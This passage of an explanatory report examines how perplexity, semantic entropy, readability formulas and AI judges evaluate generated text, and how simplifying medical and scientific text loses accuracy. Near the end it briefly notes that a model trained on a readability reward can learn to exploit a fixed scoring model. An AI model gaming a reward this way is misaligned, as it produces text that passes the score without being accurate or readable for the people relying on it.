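| Average correctness, lower-scoring articles | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Agreement between students on support (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Agreement between checking model and each student on support (kappa) | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.23 and 0.34 |

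The students agreed with each other fairly well but much less with the checking model, especially on the private model's articles. This makes the exact percentages unreliable, but it doesn't undermine the ranking of the two models, because the students also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles, even though the sample paired texts in the same broad score range. The automatic check may even have understated the difference.

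The study doesn't establish how strong the link would be for current models. GPT-J is a small model from 2021, and on most topics about half or more of its claims were unsupported. The study does show that an evaluator who chose between these models by perplexity could easily pick the one that made more unsupported claims.

### Contradictions that pass a perplexity filter

Some developers reject any generated text whose perplexity is above a fixed limit. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) did this in *LegalWiz* while building a test for systems that look for contradictions in legal documents. They had a language model write 50 documents for a fictional aerospace company and then insert contradictions, such as making remote work mandatory in one place and prohibiting it in another.

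Researchers used GPT-2 to score each document before and after adding a contradiction, and rejected any with a perplexity above 22. They also limited the increase in perplexity to about 5% when the contradiction was within a single document and 7.5% when it was with another document. Human reviewers rated the documents 4.2 out of 5 for fluency and 4.5 for coherence on average, but noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases.

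The filter kept the documents readable, as its developers intended. It can catch garbled text, an abrupt change of style or a sentence the model inserted clumsily. It can't catch two well-written statements that conflict, because the score doesn't compare them. Limiting the increase in perplexity helps only slightly. If two tokens in a 400-token document each became 1,000 times less probable, the perplexity would rise by 3.5%, within the 5% limit. A fixed limit can also reject a short or unusually worded document that contains no errors.

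Finding the contradictions required comparing statements directly. Mantravadi and colleagues combined GPT-4o, a general language model, with a model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction. The combined system classified 92.0% of sentence pairs correctly when both sentences came from the same document. It did worse when they came from different documents, where about a third of the contradictions it reported were false alarms and it missed about a quarter of the real ones.

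### Perplexity with the evidence in view

Perplexity is more informative about truth when the scoring model has the source as context. In the weekly tablet example, the false sentence scored 3.83 without the source and the correct one 4.54. If adding the source raised the probability of "week" to 0.9 and left "day" at 0.05, with the other 19 tokens still at 0.25, the correct sentence would have the lower perplexity, at 3.75 compared with 4.34.

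Lee, Bang and colleagues used perplexity for fact-checking in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (2021). They calculated the perplexity of a claim after a passage of evidence, expecting it to be higher when the evidence contradicted the claim. They needed only a few labelled examples to set the threshold between supported and unsupported claims. With two examples, the method beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer by more than 10 percentage points on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The baseline is weak, but the result shows that perplexity carries some information about whether evidence supports a claim.

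The method is most useful for comparing two versions of the same sentence, because they differ in little besides the disputed word. A single threshold for many different claims is harder to set, since long claims and common wording lower the score regardless of the evidence. Averaging also remains a problem in long summaries.

### Uncertainty as a sign of error

A system's probabilities for its own output can also help, because many invented details come from facts it barely knows. Ramesh and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Kalai and Vempala (2024) about calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things are true. Such a model must invent facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, so a model with good held-out perplexity can still invent facts. But if a model is unsure which of several answers is right,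 its answers should vary when someone asks the same question again.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this principle in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It works in three steps:

1. The system answers the same question several times.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other.
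3. The detector calculates the entropy of the groups.

Grouping matters because "once a week" and "every seven days" have different tokens but the same meaning. Entropy over the exact wording would treat this harmless variation as uncertainty. Suppose a system answers ten times how often a patient should take the weekly tablet:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 9 weekly, 1 daily | 0.33 |
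| 4 weekly, 3 daily, 2 monthly, 1 twice a week | 1.28 |
| 10 daily | 0 |

The second row would prompt a check, but the third would not, even though every answer in it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The method is not meant to catch errors that a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception.

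Ramesh and colleagues found that many errors recurred across attempts. They generated several articles for each title, grouped similar claims and counted the groups that appeared in at least two articles on the same topic. For the model with a privacy budget of 8, 28.5% of the unsupported groups on science topics recurred, compared with 23.4% of the supported ones. For the unprotected model, the figures were 23.2% and 24.3%, respectively. In this experiment, repetition did not indicate that a claim was true. However, the low temperature setting probably encouraged repetition, and counting recurring claims in articles is cruder than measuring semantic entropy for a specific question.

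The copying proof by Veličković and colleagues shows that a model can be so confident in an error that neither its token probabilities nor repeated attempts reveal it. The model gives a high probability to every token of its wrong copy. If the string has N bits, the chance that another attempt produces anything other than the same wrong copy is at most N × (γ + ε), where 1 − γ is the model's minimum confidence on the original string and ε is a small allowance for the changed input. For 1,000 bits and γ + ε = 0.00001, at least 99% of attempts would produce the same error, and the semantic entropy would be close to 0.

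High uncertainty is therefore a good reason to check a statement, but statements with low uncertainty need checking too. Uncertainty scores also fail to detect omissions. If a summary leaves out the warning about ibuprofen, there is no token to score, and comparing ten summaries that all leave it out will reveal no disagreement about it.

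## How are readability scores calculated, and what do they miss?

Readability formulas use only simple counts and don't need a language model. They are a poor guide to how easy people find generated text to read, and they don't measure its accuracy.

### The Flesch formulas

Rudolf Flesch, who campaigned for plain English, published his Reading Ease formula in 1948. A higher score means an easier text:

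Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Most scores fall between 0 and 100. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch sets 60 as the minimum for plain English and lists average scores of 92 for comics, 52 for *Time*, 32 for the *Harvard Law Review* and minus 6 for the United States tax code.

The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level uses the same two averages with different weights. Its result is a US school grade, so a lower score means an easier text, and grade 12 is the last year of high school:

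Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The warfarin source sentence has 15 words and 28 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × (28 ÷ 15) − 15.59, which is 12.3. The table compares the source sentence with the accurate rewrite (Version A) and the false one (Version B).

| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
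| Source | 15 | 1 | 28 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Version A (accurate) | 14 | 2 | 22 | 66.8 | 5.7 |
| Version B (false) | 14 | 2 | 22 | 66.8 | 5.7 |

Both versions are 6.6 grades easier than the source. Shorter sentences account for 3.1 of those grades and shorter words for the other 3.5.

Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch-Kincaid can give the same text different grade levels. Flesch's conversion table puts a Reading Ease of 66.8 at eighth or ninth grade, about three grades above the Flesch-Kincaid result. The formulas differ partly because researchers fitted them to different readers.

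### What other formulas count

Other common formulas measure the difficulty of words in different ways.

| Formula | What it counts | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | Words missing from a list of about 3,000 that American fourth-graders know, and words per sentence | 0.1579 × percentage of unlisted words + 0.0496 × words per sentence, plus 3.6365 if more than 5% of words are unlisted |
| Coleman-Liau | Letters and sentences | 0.0588 × letters per 100 words − 0.296 × sentences per 100 words − 15.8 |
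| SMOG | Words of three or more syllables in 30 sentences | 3 + the square root of the count |

Coleman-Liau uses letters because a computer can count them more reliably than syllables. SMOG accounts for sentence length indirectly. It counts the long words in a fixed number of sentences (McLaughlin, 1969, *SMOG Grading*), so a text with longer sentences tends to contain more of them and get a higher grade. McLaughlin's instructions are to round the count to the nearest perfect square before taking the square root. Thirty sentences like the warfarin source would contain 90 long words and get grade 12, while thirty like those in either rewrite would contain 30 and get grade 8.

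Dale-Chall also gives Versions A and B the same score, because the words that differ are all common. Coleman-Liau gives Version A grade 8.5 and Version B grade 9.0, but only because "you can" has one more letter than "do not".

### Where the formulas came from

Researchers create readability formulas with a statistical method called regression. They measure how hard people find a set of passages, then choose the weights for word and sentence length that best predict that difficulty. McLaughlin explains that these lengths predict difficulty because long words in English tend to have precise meanings that take effort to identify, and long sentences usually have complex grammar, so a reader has to remember several parts before combining them.

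Many of the passages used to develop readability formulas came from schools. *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces the Flesch formulas to the McCall-Crabbs *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, a set of 376 short passages with eight questions each for children in grades 3 to 7. Flesch's first formula, from 1943, predicted the grade of children who answered at least 75% of the questions correctly, and he used the same tests to develop Reading Ease. To develop SMOG, McLaughlin used 390 passages from a later edition but required every answer to be correct. He reports that SMOG was within about 1.5 grades of the correct grade in 68% of cases.

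The US Department of the Interior published another formula, Linsear Write, in 1966 to measure the complexity of official communications, and the Navy paid for the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level. For *Derivation Of New Readability Formulas* (1975), Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues tested 531 enlisted personnel, most of them recent high school graduates, on 18 passages from Navy training manuals. They deleted every fifth word and asked the readers to fill in the gaps. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half of the readers filled in at least 35% of the gaps correctly. A grade of 5.7 therefore doesn't mean that most fifth-graders would understand everything in the text.

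Kincaid and colleagues wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but the average error of their new Flesch formula, calculated from their published figures, was 2.1 grades, even on the 18 passages they had used to derive it. The formula came within one grade of the measured difficulty for only five of those passages. It put a passage about making fibre rope at grade 11.8, when the measured difficulty was 16.1.

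People wrote all these passages, and editors had presumably checked them. The sample contained no nonsense, so the researchers never tested whether a formula could distinguish it from sensible text. The link between short words and easy reading comes from ordinary human writing, so it may not hold for computer-generated text, especially when developers are trying to improve their system's score.

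### Different meanings, same score

The two Flesch formulas need only three totals: words, sentences and syllables. Any change that preserves those totals leaves the score unchanged, even if it changes the meaning or removes it. For example, Version A could be scrambled like this:

> Ibuprofen warfarin take if not you do take. Likely both more makes taking bleeding.

This text still has 14 words, two sentences and 22 syllables, so its grade is still 5.7 and its Reading Ease is still 66.8. Its perplexity would normally be high enough to show that something is wrong.

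Readability scores also miss small changes of meaning. Flesch uses "John loves Mary" as an example of a very easy sentence, with a score of 92. "John hates Mary" would score the same. In the weekly tablet example, "day" and "week" each have one syllable, so the correct and dangerous instructions get the same score. Flesch's rules also count any figure as a one-syllable word, so changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams doesn't change the score.

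Omitting important information can improve the score. The vague rewrite "Some combinations of medicines raise the risk of bleeding" has a grade of 7.6, compared with 12.3 for the source.

The scrambled text shows a fault in the formula, because a good measure of reading ease would give such hard-to-read text a bad score. Version B is as easy to read as Version A, so even a perfect measure would rate them equally. In that case, an evaluator would be mistaken to treat the score as evidence that the advice is sound.

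### Improving the score without making the text easier

Kincaid and colleagues already knew in 1975 that writers could lower a text's grade level by mechanically cutting sentences in two. Flesch advised people rewriting a difficult passage to "sprinkle periods over your piece of writing", meaning that they should split long sentences into complete shorter ones. A careful writer can do this without harm, but a computer program can add full stops anywhere, even where they leave incomplete sentences.

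To test the effect, Tanprasert and Kauchak took the output of five systems that simplify sentences from news articles and changed it in six crude ways, such as putting a full stop at a random place in a sentence or replacing its longest word with "the". They ran each test 100 times and averaged the results. The table shows the results for Dress-Ls, one of the best systems, when they changed every sentence.

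| Change to every sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Longest word replaced with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Random full stop added | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with a human-written simplification. SARI also uses the original sentence, and measures how well the output adds, keeps and deletes the right words. Higher scores are better on both. Adding full stops at random cut the readability grade by 72% but BLEU by only 18%, and it barely changed SARI. An evaluator using all three scores could easily conclude that the damaged text was the better simplification.

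Much less damage was enough to change a ranking. Before any changes, Dress-Ls had the best BLEU and SARI scores of the five systems but not the best grade. Adding a random full stop to one sentence in ten improved its grade to 4.54, which put it first on all three measures.

The same changes can ruin the warfarin advice. Replacing the longest word in each sentence of Version A gives "If you take warfarin, do not take the. Taking both makes the more likely." The grade falls from 5.7 to 2.3, although the text no longer names the second drug or the danger. A single misplaced full stop can even reverse the warning:

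> If you take warfarin, do not. Take ibuprofen. Taking both makes bleeding more likely.

This has a grade of 4.8, so by the formula it is an improvement on Version A.

Tanprasert and Kauchak worried that systems would accidentally do something similar to adding random full stops, which few developers would do on purpose. A system that tends to split sentences gets a better grade whether or not the splits help. They concluded that researchers should stop using Flesch-Kincaid to evaluate simplification, but some still use it. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) includes it among four measures, while acknowledging that it does not measure whether the grammar and meaning are correct.

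### Do the formulas agree with readers?

The formulas also do poorly on undamaged text, which is a fairer test. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) studied plain-language summaries, which explain technical work to readers without training in the field. They searched a large library of research on language processing and found 18 relevant papers published between 2013 and 2025. Flesch-Kincaid was the most common readability measure in these papers, and only four used AI judges, which are language models prompted to grade texts.

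Cachola and colleagues then compared eight formulas with human ratings. They used an existing set of 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the others. People had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for reading ease. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with the average human rating, and 0 means none.

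| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level | 0.16 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Four other formulas | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| Five AI judges | 0.45 to 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.16 means the Flesch-Kincaid grade accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ratings. Dale-Chall accounts for about 14%. The two Flesch formulas use the same counts but got different results, probably because Flesch-Kincaid gives sentence length nearly three times as much weight, relative to word length, as Flesch Reading Ease does. For summaries of science, unfamiliar words may matter more than long sentences, which would also help explain why Dale-Chall did best.

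These correlations are uncertain because the sample has only 60 summaries. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.40 for the correlation of 0.16, and from about 0.13 to 0.57 for the correlation of 0.37. The true intervals are probably wider, since several summaries describe the same paper. The results give good reason to doubt that Flesch-Kincaid works well for this kind of text, but they aren't precise enough to show which formula is best.

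One of the summaries, about a device that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome from a patient's breath, shows how the formulas go wrong. It defines the condition as "a very serious lung disease" and explains why the scientists wanted a new test. Readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5. Flesch-Kincaid gave it a grade of 13.9, which is college level, and five of the other seven formulas also put it at college level or above. The long medical terms made the score worse, and the formulas did not account for the explanations.

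The same thing happens with the warfarin source sentence. Adding "a drug that slows blood clotting" after "warfarin" would help many patients, but the grade stays at 12.3. The definition makes the sentence longer but lowers the average number of syllables per word, and the two effects cancel out.

Readability formulas can also rate expert text as easy and children's text as hard. In an example from Cachola and colleagues, Flesch-Kincaid put a medical abstract at grade 10, apparently because it is full of short abbreviations. The abstract is about "GCDC", which it spells out as glycochenodeoxycholic acid but never explains. A summary for children about wind power got a grade of 16.5, partly because of words such as "electricity". Among ten collections of summaries, Flesch-Kincaid ranked computer science abstracts written for experts as the second easiest, after the summaries for children.

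Cachola and colleagues see two reasons for the poor correlations. First, the formulas don't measure what the researchers mean by "readable". Formulas from education estimate how many years of schooling a text requires, while a plain-language summary has to give an adult without specialist knowledge a general understanding of the research. Second, syllable counts measure difficulty poorly under either definition, because they don't show whether a text explains its terms or how much background it assumes.

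### AI judges as raters of readability

An AI judge can consider explanations and assumed knowledge. Cachola and colleagues asked five language models to rate each summary from 1 to 5, telling them to imagine an adult reader and not to use readability formulas. All five agreed with the human ratings more closely than any formula did, and gave the lung disease summary 4 or 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, had the highest agreement, at 0.56, but models about a tenth its size did nearly as well.

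The judges also passed a check on texts with known audiences. Llama 3.3 70B gave average scores of 4.40 to summaries written for children and between 1.31 and 1.99 to three sets written for experts. One of the expert sets contained only single-sentence summaries, so short length alone didn't lead to high scores. The model also gave low scores, 2.06 and 2.23, to two collections that researchers use as examples of plain language.

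These results probably overstate the AI judges' performance slightly, because Cachola and colleagues tried three prompts and reported the best one in their main comparison, using the same 60 summaries to choose the prompt and measure its performance. A correlation of 0.56 also leaves more than two thirds of the variation in human ratings unexplained. AI judges don't always agree with people better than formulas do. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, cite a 2024 study in which Dale-Chall agreed with people better than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did, while Flesch Reading Ease had the lowest correlation. Newer models may be better judges, but they would need testing against human ratings too.

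Even a perfect judge of reading ease would not check accuracy. The prompt included the summary but not the scientific paper, and its only instruction was to rate how easy the summary was to read. A judge following that instruction should give Versions A and B almost the same rating.

### No agreed meaning of "simple"

Cardon and Doğruöz looked for better measures among those already proposed. They scored simplified texts with eight formulas and measured 1,066 other features, including word frequency, vocabulary variety, grammar and the links between sentences. They then compared the results with human ratings of simplicity, fluency and preservation of meaning. One dataset had 600 simplified sentences, each rated by 15 people, and the other had 500 simplified paragraphs, each rated by three.

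Among more than 1,000 measures, the strongest correlation with simplicity was 0.22 for sentences and 0.30 for paragraphs. None of the eight readability formulas ranked in the top ten in either dataset. Even these low correlations are somewhat inflated, because chance makes the best of so many measures look better than it is.

Some features correlated more strongly with preservation of meaning, at up to 0.43, but the pattern was not consistent. Simplified sentences got higher ratings for meaning when they contained more distinct words, while simplified paragraphs got lower ratings when they were longer. An evaluator couldn't use length as a sign of accuracy, because greater length would suggest higher accuracy in some kinds of text and lower accuracy in others.

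Cardon and Doğruöz conclude that the field has not clearly defined what simplification should achieve. Human ratings, automatic measures and readability features tend to agree only weakly, so it is hard to tell which is wrong. This slightly weakens the case against readability formulas, since they can't match a standard that raters don't share, but it doesn't support using them to measure quality.

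### What the formulas are still good for

The strongest argument for readability formulas is that anyone can see how they work. A writer who gets a grade of 12.3 can calculate how much of it comes from long sentences and how much from long words. An AI judge can give reasons for its rating, but those reasons may not be what caused it, and a different prompt may produce a different rating.

The scores are also reproducible if everyone counts the same way. A program always gives the same text the same grade, but two programs may differ in how they count syllables or whether they treat a colon as the end of a sentence. Kincaid and colleagues reported that repeated calculations of Reading Ease by hand had a reliability of 0.79, compared with 0.99 for a formula that used letters, which is one reason they simplified the arithmetic.

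Formulas take little computation, so they can screen very large collections, and the results can be useful when people wrote the texts without trying to improve their scores. The Navy's enlisted personnel, for example, read at about a ninth- or tenth-grade level on average, while the 18 manual passages averaged about twelfth grade by the older formulas. Kincaid and colleagues also cite an Air Force study that traced many costly mistakes to instructions that were too hard to read. A formula could show which manuals to review first, even if its score for any one manual was off by a few grades.

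McLaughlin offers some evidence that the counts are informative in this setting. He asked 64 university students to read eight magazine passages of 1,000 words each and recall as much as they could. The more long words a passage had, the fewer main ideas students recalled per minute of reading. Eight passages is a small sample, but they differed widely in difficulty, which is when a rough measure works best. Such a measure is much less useful for choosing between two summaries of the same document.

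Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend comparing systems by average sentence length, average syllables per word and the share of sentences split, instead of a single grade, because these figures show how a system changed the text. Hybrid, one of the systems they tested, had an original grade of 4.78, which was better than that of Dress-Ls. It cut the average sentence from 23.1 words to 12.4 without splitting any sentences, so it must have deleted words. Tanprasert and Kauchak suggest that these deletions may explain its BLEU score of 0.108, which was less than half that of Dress-Ls.

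## What happens to accuracy when a text is rewritten to be easier to read?

Making a text easier to read often makes it somewhat less accurate, mostly through omissions, but the amount of accuracy lost depends heavily on the system that rewrites it. A strong recent model adds few false statements when asked for a particular reading level. The losses can be larger when developers train a model to improve its readability score.

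### How simplifying causes errors

Many edits that improve a readability score can also change the meaning. Qualifiers and exceptions make sentences longer, and precise terms are often long words. Cutting "unless your doctor advises it" from an instruction shortens the sentence and removes an exception that some patients need.

The table shows four common errors, each in a possible rewrite of the warfarin sentence. The Flesch-Kincaid formula rates all four rewrites as easier to read than the original, which has a grade of 12.3.

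| Error | Rewrite | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a qualifier | Taking ibuprofen with warfarin makes you bleed. | 9.1 |
| Replacing a precise term with a broader one | If you take warfarin, do not take painkillers. | 5.2 |
| Adding an explanation that is not in the source | Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin, because both contain the same drug. | 7.8 |
| Extending a claim about one group to everyone | People should not take ibuprofen. | 7.6 |

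"Makes you bleed" turns a higher risk into a certainty. "Painkillers" also rules out paracetamol, which doctors often recommend to patients on warfarin. The two medicines don't contain the same drug, and most people can take ibuprofen.

Not every addition or cut is an error, though. *Making Science Simple* (Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pairs biomedical articles with plain-language summaries written by the researchers (in PLOS journals) or by expert editors (in eLife). Goldsack and colleagues trained a classifier to label the purpose of each sentence. In eLife, background made up 41% of the sentences in the technical abstracts and 55% in the plain-language summaries, while results made up 31% and 18%. The PLOS summaries showed the same pattern. People who simplify research well explain more and report fewer findings, so an evaluator has to judge whether each addition is true and whether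 readers need what is missing.

### Errors in simplified sentences

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions of information. Three crowd workers compared each simplified sentence with its original and judged whether it kept the main idea. Some pairs came from news articles that professionals had rewritten at a much easier level, and others from Wikipedia and its Simple English edition.

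Even when people did the rewriting, deletions removed the main idea from 43% of the news sentences and less important details from another 41%. For Wikipedia, the figures were 3.5% and 18%. The news figures overstate the loss to readers, because the editors rewrote whole articles and could move information to a neighbouring sentence. Deletions were worse where the text shrank more. News sentences that lost the main idea were 50% shorter than their originals on average, while those with no meaningful deletion were 1.5% longer.

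Cutting a few words can make a text inaccurate. One sentence in a copyright licence for manuals and other texts allowed people to add cover texts "in the Modified Version". The simplified sentence left out those four words, which extended the permission to the unmodified version, where the licence implicitly forbids it.

Devaraj and colleagues also checked the output of five simplification systems. On news sentences, substitutions destroyed the main idea in 16% of the output of Dress, an early neural system, compared with 0.8% of the human versions. Dress probably did not learn this error from its training examples, since it was so rare in them. T5, a newer model pretrained on large amounts of general text, made no such substitutions on the news sentences, but 27% of its output lost the main idea through deletions. SARI, the standard measure of simplification quality, correlated only weakly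 with these errors, with correlations from −0.28 to 0.27 depending on the system and the type of error.

In a medical example, the original reported no difference in operating time or complication rates between two groups. A system wrote that there was not enough evidence to tell whether there was an important difference. Both sentences are fluent, but a patient choosing between treatments could draw different conclusions from them.

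### Hospital summaries for patients

Later language models write far fewer garbled sentences, but doctors still find errors when they check simplified medical documents. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite 50 discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay and the care needed afterwards. The new versions scored significantly higher for understandability. However, only 56 of 100 reviews rated the summary entirely complete, and 18 raised safety concerns about omissions and inaccuracies.

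In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, GPT-4o rewrote 20 cardiology summaries in two ways, and 12 medical experts rated the results. The rewrites were significantly easier to read according to all three readability formulas used.

| Experts agreed that the summary was | Whole document at once | One section at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
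| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Comprehensible for patients | 88% | 97% |

Each column covers 60 ratings, so the gap in correctness comes from only three. The gap in completeness comes from about eight, which suggests that a model may leave out less when it works through a document in sections. Even then, the experts did not agree in 12% of their ratings that the summary was harmless.

### Claims that become too broad

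Summaries of research often turn a finding about the people in one study into a general claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which came from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it met any of three conditions:

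- It described a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", instead of the people studied.
- It used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the sample.
- It recommended an action.

Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% already contained a broad conclusion. The odds of finding one in a model's summary were twice as high. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

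Peters and Chin-Yee also compared OpenAI and DeepSeek models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. If half of the expert summaries contained one, about 83% of the models' summaries would. In the tests on abstracts, summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals.

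Asking for accuracy made things worse. The table shows how often ChatGPT-4o's summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion.

| Text | Share with a broad conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Summaries after a simple request | 65% |
| Summaries after a request to work step by step | 75% |
| Summaries after a request to avoid inaccuracies | 80% |

The changes counted in these figures vary in importance. Writing "the drug reduces pain" instead of "the drug reduced pain" may do no harm if the trial was large and representative, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were justified. Their prompts asked only for a summary, so the models broadened claims even without being told to simplify.

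In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, simplify summaries of computer science papers for readers from other scientific fields. These readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons.

The rewritten text lost some of the original's precision. One paper reported an F1 score of 86.6%, and GPT-4o-mini changed this to an "accuracy" of 86.6%, which is a different measure. The model also replaced "computational lexicon" with "computer-based dictionary", which an outsider may well find more helpful.

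Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries, keeping technical terms where accuracy required them and preserving the strength of the claims. Their versions had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.0, compared with 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini's, so an evaluator using the formula would have preferred the unedited summaries. Im and Färber did not ask readers to rate the edited versions, so it is unclear whether the extra precision made them harder to understand.

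### Is the loss inherent?

An error in a simplified text may have nothing to do with the simplification, because chatbots also make errors when nobody asks for plain language. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, put 20 questions about pulmonary contusion, a bruised lung, to three chatbots in August 2026. They did not ask for simple answers, and each chatbot's median grade was at college level. Physicians found 44 faults in the 60 answers:

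| Fault | Number | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 23 | 52% |
| Invented content | 11 | 25% |
| Outdated advice | 6 | 14% |
| Other false or misleading statement | 4 | 9% |

Nine of ChatGPT's 20 answers contained at least one fault, as did 9 of DeepSeek's and 18 of Doubao's. Invented content, including unsupported drug doses, was less common than omissions, but Xu and colleagues consider it more dangerous because patients may act on it. Readability and quality were only weakly related, and ChatGPT, which had the best overall quality score, also wrote the hardest text to read.

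A fairer test compares answers to the same questions with and without a target reading level. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 questions about eye conditions, taken from YouTube comments. In the most effective of its three methods, a program calculated the Flesch Reading Ease of each question, and the prompt told the model to answer at the corresponding level. The table compares this method with giving no instruction about reading level. Completeness is scored from 1 to 3.

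| Model | Accuracy, no target | Accuracy, with target | Completeness, no target | Completeness, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 100% | 99.75% | 2.91 | 2.80 |
| Gemini 3 | 98.75% | 98.25% | 2.91 | 2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 95.75% | 2.95 | 2.90 |
| OSS-20b | 90% | 85.5% | 2.76 | 2.63 |

GPT 5.2 gave one fewer accurate answer out of 400 when it was given the readability target. Accuracy fell more for OSS-20b, a small open model. It dropped to 83.75% when the prompt instead gave the model the Flesch formula and asked it to estimate the readability level itself, which was the only significant drop within any one model.

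This is good evidence that strong models can change reading level without adding false statements, but it is weaker evidence about omissions. AI judges marked an answer as accurate if nothing in it was clinically wrong, even if it left out details from an ophthalmologist's reference answer. The completeness score measured only whether the answer addressed each medical question the person had asked. An answer that dropped an important exception could therefore get full marks for both accuracy and completeness. This helps explain why GPT 5.2 looks nearly perfect here, while Xu and colleagues found faults in almost half of the answers from a newer ChatGPT model. Five of those nine faults were omissions. The target reading level also matched that of the question, so many answers didn't need to be easy to read.

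Romoff, Brunette and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *The role of large language models in improving the readability*. They asked three chatbots to summarise 19 articles on spine care, then told them twice that the text was still unclear. The final versions were 1.9 to 3.5 grades easier than the originals, and two physicians found no invented content. However, the average length fell from 1,269 words to about 150. The evaluation had a similar gap, because the physicians used a three-point scale that covered errors in the remaining text but not the importance of what was removed.

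*RepQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that can detect omissions. For each of 533 health questions from the public, a second model answered a multiple-choice question using the generated answer as its reference. If the generated answer left out the relevant fact, the second model was more likely to choose wrongly. Qiu and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions that the second model could answer from its own knowledge, but some may remain.

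They asked 25 models to write at grade 6 without medical jargon. On questions asking for advice, the models differed widely:

| Model | Grade of its answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.0 | 81.3% |
| o4-mini | 3.1 | 80.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.8 | 61.6% |

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote almost as simply as Qwen 2.5 32B but kept much more of the information. It kept nearly as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet while writing about six grade levels lower. This is strong evidence that accuracy does not fall by a fixed amount with each grade level of simplification.

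Explaining a term takes extra words, so a text that must be both simple and short has to leave something out. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tested how quickly people could answer questions about news passages. Versions simplified by professional editors were 8% longer than the originals, but readers finished about 15% faster than the length would predict. Laban and colleagues concluded that good simplification can involve lengthening a text.

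### Training a model on a readability score

Developers can also use a readability score as a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several versions of a text, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. If a false or empty version scores well, the model will learn to produce more text like it.

Laban and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to simplify news in this way. Their reward multiplied several scores, each between 0 and 1:

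- **Simplicity** measured whether the Flesch-Kincaid grade fell by a suitable amount and whether the new words were more common.
- **Fluency** compared the rewrite's average log-probability with the original's, and also used a classifier trained to tell the system's text from human writing.
- **Salience** measured how well another model could fill in missing words in the original after reading the rewrite.
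- **Guardrails** set the whole reward to zero if the rewrite was less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times as long as the original, or if it contained a name that the original did not.

The scores were multiplied, so a good score on one couldn't make up for a very bad score on another. The fluency score was a perplexity check that fell to zero if the rewrite's average log-probability was at least 1.3 lower than the original's, meaning its perplexity was at least about 3.7 times as high. Laban and colleagues added the classifier because a model can learn to exploit a fixed scoring model, for example by changing capital letters.

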